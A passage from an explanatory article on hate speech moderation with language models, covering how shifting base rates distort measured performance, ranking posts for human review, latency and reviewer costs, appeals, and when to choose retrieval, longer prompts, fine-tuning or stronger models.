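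A change in how common hate is can also look like a change in a model's performance. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which the paper attributes to changing language. But one model labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the posts fell from about half to about 30%. That change alone would lower GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63 if its error rates stayed the same. The study also found that the models that ranked highest on fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck and Latent Hatred, were not the ones that did best on the dated posts, a more useful result for a platform choosing a model.

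### Ranking posts for people to review

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured these problems on real traffic. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average across the languages, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

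The team tested open classifiers, GPT-5.1 and Google's Perspective, all without retrieval. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because its prompt counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators followed Twitter's narrower rule against direct attacks and incitement. Newer models may also do better. Many of the classifiers' false positives were offensive language that attacked no protected group.

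The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. A moderator who read only those top-scoring tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). With the staffing that Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would have cost more, 16.6% of revenue, because two-thirds of them got no early engagement. They assumed that moderators would judge every hateful tweet correctly and act soon after it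 appeared.

When a platform's moderators work through a ranked list of posts, the most useful measure of retrieval is how many hateful posts it moves into the part of the list they have time to read. If they can review 3,000 posts a day, the platform should compare the number of hateful posts in the top 3,000 with and without retrieval. The model has to give each post a score, because "yes" or "no" answers aren't enough to rank the posts.

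### Latency, cost and appeals

In Majumdar and colleagues' test, ten retrieved examples added 71 milliseconds to the median time for the smaller Llama model. That delay hardly matters if the platform checks posts after publishing them, but it could in a live chat. The platform should measure the slowest 5% of requests as well as the median, under normal load.

Human review can cost more than the model. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each English-language reviewer costs $20 an hour and reviews 100 tweets an hour, with three reviewers per tweet, for a total of $0.60 per tweet. In the example with 100,000 posts, retrieval reduces the number of flagged posts from 5,650 to 4,760. If people review every flagged post, that saves $534, or $5.34 per 1,000 posts processed. Retrieval would save money overall if it added less than that to the cost of running the system, including staff time to maintain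 the library. This doesn't count the benefit of catching an extra 100 hateful posts. With one reviewer per post, the limit falls to $1.78 per 1,000 posts.

Appeals provide another check, but only on removals, so they don't reveal hate speech that the platform missed. A fall in successful appeals could mean that decisions have improved, that the platform removes less, or that users have given up. Moderators can learn more by reviewing a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. The person reviewing an appeal should also see the retrieved passages given to the model. Posts restored on appeal are good additions to the retrieval library, but staff must then keep them out of later tests.

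### Retrieval, a longer prompt, fine-tuning or a stronger model

Before building a retrieval system, staff can take 100 posts the model misclassified, add the most helpful passage they can find by hand to each, and run the model again. If it still gets most of them wrong, a better search won't help, and the platform should try a stronger model. If the passages correct most of the errors, the model lacked information, and the platform then needs to work out how to supply it. Staff should also run the same test on 100 posts the model classified correctly, to see how many it gets wrong with the added text.

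Retrieval is the best choice when the missing information changes often or is too long for one prompt, as with new slang, local events or a large body of past decisions. Someone has to keep the library accurate, and the search has to find the right entry for indirect posts, which is often the hardest part.

A longer prompt is better than retrieval when the policy and a few good examples fit into it, because a fixed prompt is easier to test and cache. It is the sensible first option for a platform with one short hate speech policy.

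Fine-tuning suits a platform with many reliable labels, a large volume of posts and a policy that rarely changes. RoBERTa-base needed 13 milliseconds per text, which would be hard to match with any large model, and HS-RAG scored lower than a fine-tuned model in English and French.

A **stronger model** makes sense when the errors come from misreading irony or confusing a quotation with an attack, since retrieving more facts won't correct those errors. It may also correctly interpret slang that the platform would otherwise have to look up. The higher price matters less if the platform uses the model on only a small share of posts.

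A large platform will probably combine these methods. A fine-tuned classifier could rank every post, a stronger model with retrieval could reclassify the top few percent, and moderators could decide the cases still in doubt. Because the classifier will rank some implicit hate near the bottom, the platform should also send a small random sample of low-ranked posts through the whole process and count the hateful posts it finds.
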